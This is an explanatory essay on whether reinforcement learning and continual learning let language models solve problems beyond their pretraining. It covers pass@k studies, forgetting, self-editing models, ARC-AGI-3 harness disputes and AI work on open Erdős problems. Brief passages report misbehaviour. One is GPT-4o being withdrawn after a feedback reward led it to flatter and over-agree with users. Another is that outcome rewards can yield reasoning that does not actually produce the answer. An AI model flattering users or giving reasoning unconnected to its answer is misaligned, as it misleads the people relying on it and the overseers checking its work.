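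Part of the advantage that Liu and colleagues originally reported for ProRL may also have come from learning how to present an answer. The starting model often wrote its answer in a form that the checker rejected, whereas ProRL had been trained on the same collection of puzzles and had learned what form to use. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more lenient before comparing the two models.

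The losses also show that RLVR does more than select among existing answers. Wu and colleagues prove that pure selection, which makes all correct answers to a question more likely by the same factor, can never lower pass@k. Pure selection can also turn a question that the model solved in 0.01% of attempts into one that it solves half the time, if it multiplies the odds of success by 10,000. Real training falls short of this ideal, probably because all questions share one set of weights, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Shared weights could also help the model solve problems on which it never earned a reward.

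Training length alone does not seem to explain the conflicting results. In the table of training steps, coverage fell as ordinary RLVR continued. In another run, Wu and colleagues saw pass@256 on olympiad problems fall from 88% to about 80% over 300 steps. ProRL used longer training and methods to preserve variety, yet it still lost more solvable questions than it gained. If long training helps, it seems to help on particular tasks.

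### Lucky guesses and lost variety

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a high pass@k may partly reflect luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would guess the right one at least once about 64% of the time. A model that spreads its guesses widely can therefore get a higher pass@k than one that settles on a wrong answer, even if it is no better at mathematics.

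Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On the AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes get right by guessing without any reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for five of the six it had solved, and its RLVR-trained version had one for four of the six it had solved. These numbers are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion. A program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed in programming too. On one programming benchmark, Wu and colleagues counted 10 problems that only ProRL solved and 21 that only its starting model solved. Guessing therefore probably makes the decline in mathematics look larger than it is, but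 does not explain all of it.

Loss of variety is a better explanation. On five mathematics benchmarks, ProRL raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of the model's final answers, a measure of how widely they spread, fell by half. Concentrating on the most promising answer helps when the model has one attempt, but if that answer is wrong, most of a thousand attempts will repeat it.

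Yue and colleagues tried to restore the lost variety by making the trained model choose its tokens more randomly, until its output was as varied, token by token, as the starting model's. This helped a little, but the trained model still fell behind. That may be because more varied wording does not necessarily mean more varied ways of solving the problem. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL was already less predictable than its starting model in its choice of individual tokens, yet its final answers agreed with one another more often.

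### Tasks that pretraining did not cover

Pretraining text contains a great deal of school and competition mathematics, which may leave RLVR little to add. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models, with 100 million weights, entirely on artificial word problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

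RLVR improved pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of the familiar lengths, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had not practised and had almost never solved before RLVR. The largest rise was 42 percentage points. Practice on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not produce comparable gains.

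The models also needed to have seen some of the subject matter in pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues set the same kind of problem in a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo, RLVR failed if that context made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, it succeeded even on long problems.

This makes task choice the best explanation of the conflict, but it also makes it harder to distinguish creating an ability from selecting one. Suppose a model gets each of 20 operations right 60% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so its pass@128 is less than 0.5%. If RLVR on shorter problems raises its reliability to 97% per operation, it solves the whole problem more than half the time. RLVR has then created an ability to solve whole problems by making already common successes on single operations more common. Wu and colleagues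 suggest a similar explanation for some of ProRL's gains.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities. It uses an adapted version of Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots according to the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. The researchers invented a programming notation for the factories, so no training text could have contained solutions in it. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. Those 12,800 failures imply an average success rate below about 0.02%.

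Ordinary RLVR failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a factory handled correctly, and after this warm-up they returned to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, but then its success rate rose suddenly, and by the end it could solve every test puzzle.

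This is hard to explain as only a change in how often the model produced answers it already knew. A critic could still say that the model was expressing old concepts in a new notation, since programmers have long known how to search for a pattern with a simple machine. Sun and colleagues' other results give this reply some support. On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up never led to a full solution. They also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls, and it learned to combine separate skills, such as handling a moving box and gravity together, in 60% to 70% of cases. But its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of idea, such as finding the special starting conditions under which a ball repeats its path exactly.

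### New combinations

Combining known skills may be enough for a lot of useful work, so it matters whether RLVR can teach models to do this. Experiments often use chains of simple operations on text, such as moving the first letter of "abcd" to the end, giving "bcda", and then replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, giving "cdeb". Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that RLVR could teach a model to combine operations it already knew individually. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 of their operations and also found that RLVR after supervised training substantially improved performance on chains of different lengths.

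Other studies found less benefit from RLVR. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark by some of the same researchers as the Manufactoria study, found that RLVR strengthened individual skills but that models mostly failed when a problem required two of them together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RLVR extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if supervised training had included some two-part examples. Without them, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four text operations never reached 3% accuracy. After a supervised warm-up on combinations, the model scored about 40%, and RLVR then raised this to about 50%.

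Most of these results fit the explanation that RLVR can extend a way of solving problems once the model occasionally succeeds with it, but can't easily produce the first success. Whether a model ever combines two skills by chance depends on its pretraining and on how the skills fit together, which would explain why researchers disagree about whether the model needs examples of the combination.

Cai and colleagues turned this into a training method. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve, then showed it worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit before continuing with RLVR. They repeated this process three times. On average across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The models needed few worked solutions, but a teacher still had to provide them.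 The benchmarks included two years of the AIME, whose answers can be guessed.

### Without an automatic checker

All these gains depended on a program that could tell right answers from wrong ones, and in Manufactoria it also had to detect partial success. Theorem proving suits RLVR well because a formal checker can verify every step. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on automatic checkers a bottleneck, since many subjects have no agreed answer to check against. It proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning without using correct answers. Sun and colleagues hope that detailed marking schemes and simulations can give partial credit in science, as test cases do in programming.

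It is unclear how much such substitutes can teach. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which RLVR improved models' scores even when the rewards were noisy or spurious. A reward that carries little information about correctness can't teach a model to solve a new kind of problem, so it presumably encouraged useful habits the model already had. Higher scores after training without a checker may have the same explanation. To show that the method taught something new, researchers would need a result like the one in Manufactoria, where a model went from almost no successes to many.

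*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding only correct final answers does not ensure that a model's written reasoning affects the answer or lets a reader verify it. To test how much answers depended on the reasoning, it cut chains of thought short at various points. The finding matters in fields where people would have to judge the reasoning because they can't check the result. Zhang and colleagues found that also rewarding correct steps helped, but they could do this only because they had generated the problems and knew every step.

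The lack of a checker also changes what a user gains from RLVR. A programmer with good tests can generate 1,000 programs and keep one that works, so a fall in pass@1,000 is a loss for them. Someone who wants a business plan can't tell which of 1,000 plans would succeed, so they care much more about whether the first is good. RLVR would be valuable to that person even if it only made rare successes common, but business plans are also hard to reward automatically.

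### A ceiling that training can raise

The Manufactoria result is enough to reject the claim that pretraining sets a strict ceiling. It also counts somewhat against Ruthenis's view of LLM competence as a scattered set of solutions from the training data, because the model learned to solve a family of puzzles whose solutions it had never seen. It gives less reason to think RLVR can supply the deep new concepts Byrnes has in mind, because models in these experiments extended or recombined what they knew much more readily than they found a new kind of solution.

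All of this growth happened during training. Researchers chose the puzzles, wrote the tests, decided when to stop giving partial credit and ended the run. RLVR could therefore enlarge the solvable set enormously before release without contradicting the first premise of the fixed-set argument, that a released model's solvable set is fixed. It also wouldn't contradict Byrnes's claim about continual learning, which covers models trained with RLVR too.

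## Can language models keep learning after release?

A developer could keep training a model after release, through reinforcement learning or another method. The model would then learn from the people who use it, and the customer whose supplier sells tiles in tens would have to explain this only once. The set of problems the model can solve would no longer be fixed. Developers still freeze the weights of nearly every model they release, partly because new training can damage what a network learned earlier and partly because it is hard to tell what a model should learn from its users.

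### Why developers freeze the weights

The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. It can happen even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. In the first task, the input (1, 1) should give 4, and gradient descent raises both weights equally until they reach (2, 2). In the second task, the input (1, 0) should give 5. Only the first weight affects this output, so training raises it to 5 and leaves the other at 2. The model now gets the second task right, but its answer to the first has changed from 4 to 7.

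The weights (5, −1) would solve both tasks, so the model did not forget because it lacked capacity. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that real networks also typically do well on two tasks when trained on both together, even if they forget the first when trained on the tasks in turn. Training the small model on a mix of old and new examples, which researchers call replay, would bring its weights to (5, −1). But replay requires the developer to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

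In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen argues that researchers spent years on the wrong problems. He thinks scale and pretraining have greatly reduced both forgetting and loss of plasticity, the declining ability to learn that affected the Atari agents. LLMs are trained in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased the last. Wider networks forget less, partly because their updates for different tasks overlap less. In the small model, if the second task's input had been (1, −1), training would have raised one weight and lowered the other by the same amount, leaving the first answer at 4. A large network can change in many more ways without disturbing earlier answers. Even when a network seems to have forgotten a task, its inner layers often keep the relevant information, and retraining the output layers can recover the skill.

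*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer, is more pessimistic. It says forgetting is as inevitable in modern LLMs as it was in the tiny networks of 35 years ago, and mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. Lampinen has the better argument about training that engineers supervise, since engineers routinely add new skills to large models without ruining them. But they choose and mix the data for each stage, so their success doesn't show that a model could safely learn from whatever its users type.

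Choosing what to learn from is a separate problem. If a model trains on the conversation about tiles, it might start rounding up every customer's order, even when the supplier sells single tiles. The rule was true of one supplier, and the user may not have said whether it applies to others. Conversations also contain jokes, false claims and the model's own mistakes, and most users never report whether the advice worked.

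When users do give feedback, it can be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had helped weaken the reward that kept flattery in check. Transformer adds that hostile users could easily turn a constantly updating model racist.

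Keeping a separate model for each user would also be expensive. A model the size of the larger Olmo takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so copies for a million users would take up 64 million gigabytes. Providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which they couldn't do if everyone had a different model. A single shared model would avoid this expense, but an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, raises the question of how it could stay coherent if many people were changing it at once.

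Lampinen thinks the most important remaining problem is cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and the new concept may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. LLMs have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn an entirely new domain as efficiently or reliably as one might expect. His point is close to Byrnes's complaint that people confuse keeping track of information with building knowledge. Unlike Byrnes, Lampinen thinks existing methods might turn out to be enough, and he doubts that continual learning is necessary for any particular goal.

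### Ways to retain something new

Researchers and companies use at least six methods to make learning last.

| Method | What changes | What persists | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory stores | Text that the software can put into the context window | The stored text | Released frontier products |
| Self-generated training data | Weights | Whatever later training doesn't overwrite | Open models with billions of weights |
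| Generated adapters | Small matrices added to frozen weights | The adapter, which users can remove | Small open models |
| Self-distillation | Weights | Whatever later training doesn't overwrite | Open models with billions of weights |
| Parts that update at different speeds | A memory network or prompt quickly, other weights slowly | Mostly what the slower parts absorb | About 1.3 billion weights for Nested Learning |
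| Periodic retraining on use | Weights, in batches | The next version of the model | Commercial products, including coding models |

Saved notes, such as the one about the supplier who sells in tens, are the most widely used method. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback.

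An experiment at Georgia Tech suggests that training is more useful than notes for connecting facts, but less useful for storing them. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including one in which Brazil wins the 2034 World Cup. They had one language model write news articles, questions and examples of right and wrong answers about these events, then trained another model on them. After this training, Google's open model Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly, against 53.73% with one of the best alternative methods. The advantage was especially large on questions that required connecting several events. But on exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, the trained models sometimes did worse than a database search. The experiment used only concepts the models already knew, such as elections and storms.

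MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, a 2025 MIT system in which a model writes its own training data from an input and works out how best to train on it. For a passage about a historical event, the model might list the passage's implications. SEAL trains the model on this list, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of list that led to better answers, so the model learns to write better training data. With a model of 7 billion weights, Adam Zweiger and colleagues raised accuracy on such questions to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when they trained it on the passages alone. However, the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

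Self-distillation goes further in reducing this loss. The same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher has the new material in its context. The student writes an answer y to a question x, and training reduces the average of

log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, c),

where c is the new material and the second term comes from the teacher. Suppose the student gives "408" a probability of 90% on the tile problem, while the teacher, which can see the supplier's terms, gives it 1%. The difference is 4.5, so training makes 408 much less likely. On a question that the supplier's terms don't affect, the two probabilities are about equal and training changes little. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used demonstrations as the new material and taught one model several skills in sequence without it getting worse at the earlier ones. Ordinary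 imitation of the same demonstrations caused much more forgetting.

Both methods require a training run for each batch of material. Developers can make this cheaper with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, they train one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, then add their product to the original. They therefore train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to Transformer, a whole adapter takes about as much memory as a short iPhone video, so a separate adapter for each user is realistic. But Transformer doubts that such small additions can handle large changes in skill.

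Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, released in February 2026, avoids training the model on each document. A second network, trained in advance on many documents, turns each new one into an adapter in a single pass. In one test, the adapted model almost always found a fact hidden in a text more than four times as long as its normal context window. A reader of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* cited the system as evidence that LLMs were catching up with human learning. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as real continual learning. The hidden-fact test gives him no reason to change his mind, because it measures storage. Another reader asked whether a much larger adapter, with as many numbers as the model itself, could hold a whole new field. Such an adapter might have enough capacity, but the network producing it would have to understand the field well enough to get the numbers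 right.

Other researchers have built networks whose parts change at different speeds. Google's Titans design keeps its main network frozen and adds a small memory network, which updates its weights when its input is surprising. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, uses a hierarchy of fast and slow layers, so that the fast ones can absorb new information while the slow ones protect old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but its largest version had only 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. Google did not test whether HOPE could acquire new skills in realistic settings, and Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, doubted that the method was enough.

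In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues get a similar effect from an ordinary LLM by treating its prompt as the fast part. Their software revises the prompt in response to written feedback, while reinforcement learning changes the weights more slowly. Task details can go into the prompt, so the weights have less to encode. The method needed as little as a third of the examples that reinforcement learning alone did, and the model's output probabilities drifted up to 70% less from those of the original. When the tasks kept changing, the model continued to learn new ones after reinforcement learning alone had stalled. This is encouraging evidence of plasticity, but it doesn't show cumulative learning, which would require models that had learned the earlier tasks to learn the later ones faster than models that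 hadn't.

### Released systems that learn from use

Some commercial products already retrain their models on data from their use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its Composer model with reinforcement learning on users' real coding sessions, as often as every five hours. Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, offers similar retraining to other companies. Inc. Russia reports that customers connect an open model to their applications, and the platform collects feedback and retrains the model automatically. One customer, the legal software company Harvey, uses it to teach models the details of contract analysis. According to Inc. Russia, another startup, Noeri, plans systems that revise their own instructions and sometimes retrain individual models, but Noeri has not published independent tests.

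These products come close to what Patel wanted from an assistant that improves on the job. Experience at work changes their weights, and nobody has to write a new lesson for each correction. But engineers designed the feedback and the training procedure, and each model mainly learns one kind of work. A coding tool also gets unusually good feedback, because users accept or reject its changes and tests show whether the code runs.

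No leading laboratory seems to have released a general model whose weights change continuously as people use it, although one could be using such a model internally. In December 2026, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* still described the reasoning models that businesses use as needing repeated guidance, like new employees. Mark Girolami, a founder of Devotion AI Labs, thinks this is mainly due to how people design and deploy AI systems, not necessarily to a fundamental limit of the architecture. He has a commercial interest in this explanation, because his company sells a separate model that learns how an organization works and improves the prompts it sends to a frontier model.

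The lack of a release also counts against some optimistic forecasts. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, by then at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nothing made public by early December clearly showed that it had been. But a delay of a year or two would not be strong evidence that the problem is fundamental, especially since companies may hold back a working method because of its cost or the risk of abuse.

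### Models that edit their own weights

In November 2026, two preprints described models that do part of the engineers' job. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had a model with 27 billion weights diagnose its own failures and write code that changed its weights directly, without gradient descent. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had never seen. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by an automated newsroom, reports that the model submitted three edits and withdrew five in the main experiment's eight reported sessions. It adds that every session began with the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another, and that versions of the model with 4 and 9 billion weights made edits that broke them.

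*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) lets improvements build up, because the edited model writes the next edit. After five successful edits, accuracy on 500 unseen problems rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. With four answers to each problem, this is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The number of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts rose by 11, but four attempts are far too few to show that the original model couldn't solve the newly solved problems.

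An edit can also raise a model's score without teaching it anything new. The Rio Times describes an experiment at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Changing so few weights probably didn't teach the model that much mathematics. Astra stopped one small model from repeating itself endlessly, but it could not improve another that rarely had this problem. Such edits may mostly remove faults that keep a model from using what it has already learned.

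Fan and colleagues' model and the one in *Recursive Self-Editing* both used graded answers to mathematics problems. The models chose the edits, but the grades showed which answers were wrong and, in *Recursive Self-Editing*, also determined which edits were kept. So neither system was closed in the sense that matters to Byrnes.

### Can a closed loop form new concepts?

Byrnes accepts that a system which repeatedly trains on its own output would be a real continual learner, but doubts that LLMs could use such a loop to invent useful concepts. He has not argued for this at length, though one possible argument follows from his view of context. In self-distillation, a model is trained to do without the new material what it can already do with that material in its context window. If it can't understand a textbook in context, this training won't add that understanding to its weights.

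That argument is weaker if the model can learn the book in stages. Suppose a model that has never seen linear algebra can understand only the first chapter in context. Once training has moved that chapter into the weights, the model no longer has to work out what a matrix is before starting the second. It can use all its layers for the new ideas, and then repeat the process. Byrnes's limit on serial depth applies between updates, so frequent updates could get around it. The toy system that developers retrained every four weeks finished its field this way. If self-distillation works as well for unfamiliar concepts as it does for ordinary skills, a loop could learn a field that somebody else has written down.

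Inventing a field is harder, because the model has to judge its own ideas. If one in five of its new claims is correct and it judges nine claims in ten correctly, then out of 100 claims it would accept 18 correct ones and eight false ones. About 69% of its new training data would then be correct, compared with 20% of the original claims. Imperfect judgment can therefore still improve the training data, as long as the mistakes are fairly random. If the model consistently accepts a certain bad argument, it will keep producing that argument and training on it, which reinforces the error.

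A proof checker prevents this in formal mathematics, and experiments can prevent it in science. Byrnes noted that mathematicians managed without proof checkers, but they had colleagues who disagreed with them and practical problems that exposed their mistakes. One of his readers argued that people need outside data as much as models do, and that babies sealed in a box for a hundred years would never learn to speak. The example is doubtful, since deaf children in Nicaragua developed a new sign language together from the late 1970s without adult signers to copy. But a fair comparison should give the LLMs everything Byrnes gives his sealed geniuses, including a simulated world to act in and other LLMs to argue with.

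Many optimists, including the reader of Byrnes's post who came to favour occasional fine-tuning, expect continual learning to require only modest advances. Karpathy estimates that the field is "three or four or five" major papers away from it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks developers will get something indistinguishable from human learning just by continuing to scale. Lampinen suggests that notes, retrieval and distillation might be enough together, and that the main difficulty may be the expense of updating weights often or separately for each user. He also takes seriously the possibility that developers will have to remove the sharp division between context and weights.

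Part of this disagreement comes from different standards. A reader asked Byrnes to imagine someone who learns metalworking from a blacksmith one day and violin-making the next, then makes a metal violin without help. This person learns only by imitation, but most employers would be delighted with them. Better versions of current methods could plausibly produce an AI like this. The results so far support the optimists on retaining skills and facts, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can form a concept that nobody has taught it.

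An experiment could test this by keeping a branch of mathematics out of a model's training data and then letting the model study it without a textbook or answer key. The model could write notes, run programs, debate copies of itself and update its weights, all without help from engineers. Researchers would save a copy after each round and test it on withheld problems, with an empty context window. They would also give the original model the same amount of computing for extra attempts, to check whether the process had only made rare successes more common. If later copies kept solving problems far too hard for the original, and learned the next part of the subject faster than earlier copies did, Byrnes would be wrong about closed systems. If progress stopped after a few rounds in several well-funded attempts with different methods, his view would look much stronger.

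If language models could be made to keep learning after release, Byrnes's argument about imitation would still stand, because the learning would come from code that updates the weights. The result would also fit Patel's view that LLMs lack continual learning but can still be the basis of AGI. One of Byrnes's readers noted that researchers should be able to turn such a learner into a frozen model that keeps most of the understanding it has gained. Frozen weights could then hold the new concepts, even if a frozen model could not have developed them.

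To judge how much credit LLMs deserved, researchers could run the loop again from random weights. If it worked only when it started from a pretrained LLM, it would be hard to call LLMs a dead end, even though they had needed an addition that critics had long asked for. If it worked about as well without pretraining on text, Sutton would have the stronger claim to being right.

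## What the record on unfamiliar problems shows

Nobody seems to have run that experiment. But developers and outside testers have given frozen models many problems that were new to the models, including some that were new to everyone. A success is stronger evidence if nobody had solved the problem before, if people did little to set it up and check the answer, and if solving it took a new concept rather than a new arrangement of old ones.

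### Puzzles and games

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of how systems handle unfamiliar tasks, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a typical puzzle from the harder second version, a small key in one corner might pair each colour with a number of holes. The solver must realize that it is a key, count the holes in the grey shapes elsewhere, and colour each shape to match. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering other answers doesn't help much. Leading models scored about 3.0% on the second version in May 2025. OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

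These puzzles require combining simple ideas such as holes, counting and colours, so current models must be doing more than retrieving stored programs, in Chollet's terms. The scores are little evidence for or against Byrnes's claim about new sciences, because the puzzles can be solved with concepts that ordinary people already have.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. In one of them, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to discover what the controls do, how the guards behave and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released this version in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and in September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6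 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra.

ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness, called Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. The table shows Astra's score with each harness.

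| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than it did on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 62.7% measures Astra's performance when it must decide for itself what to write down, under the same conditions as other companies' models. The 99.9% measures Astra together with OpenAI's system for managing its memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness, which greatly exaggerates the progress between the two models.

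Neither harness is clearly right. OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official setup made Sol look much worse than it was. The Decoder explains that the setup discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, a handicap no human player has. ARC Prize replied that standard conditions keep the comparison fair, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. The dispute reflects an old ambiguity about whether "an LLM" means a frozen model or a larger system built around one.

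Astra quickly learned the rules of unfamiliar games with its weights frozen. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote software for the maze game, including a route finder, a model of the patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Chollet could take this as support for his view that general systems must write and check new programs for new tasks, but an LLM wrote these programs.

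The games are small, though. ARC Prize's human players attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or around ten minutes each. The rules never change at random, and every game has a definite goal. Because some of the official games are public, developers can also train models on similar games of their own. The scores are good evidence that a frozen model can work out a small set of rules from experience, but they can't show whether it could keep learning for months. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

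### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics offers harder problems and better checks. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems. The testing organization Epoch AI keeps the answers mostly secret. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the test saturated. But people had already solved these problems, so no model needed an idea new to mathematics.

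Open problems avoid this limitation if nobody has already solved them. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, had missed. Genuine solutions followed in 2026, but companies usually announced them without saying how many problems they had tried, what the attempts had cost or how much people had helped.

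Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a test to fix this. Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's conjectures that were open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, without human help or internet access. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checked that the proof was valid and that it addressed the right statement.

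Astra solved two of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets or different settings, but these don't count towards its score. The table covers all its attempts.

| Conjecture about | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
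| Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates for graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first conjecture, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be as small a share of 2^n as we like if n is big enough.

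This is hard to explain as memory, since there was no solution to remember. Nor was it a lucky guess, as a right answer to a multiple-choice question can be, because Lean checks every step. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of the graph conjecture contain three distinct arguments. Roitblat would note that people chose the questions and translated them into a formal language, and that a program checked the answers, but Astra still had to work out how to solve each problem.

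The researchers made 172 more attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures and solved none of them. These results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a result OpenAI thought worth publishing. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), nearly all the results came from one standard prompt, with the instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

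Some of the manuscripts claim major advances. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which says that the important zeros of a certain function all have real part 1/2. The manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had not been able to rule out values arbitrarily close to 1. Another manuscript claims a faster way to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers. The time a computer needs for this grows roughly as n to some power, and the manuscript claims to lower the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. If it is right, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2, though nobody has yet found a practical case in which the new method is faster.

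Some of the results have been verified much more thoroughly than others. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious.

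Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team found a mismatch between OpenAI's Lean code and the accompanying paper. The team's leader thinks the code probably contains a valid but different solution. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denies.

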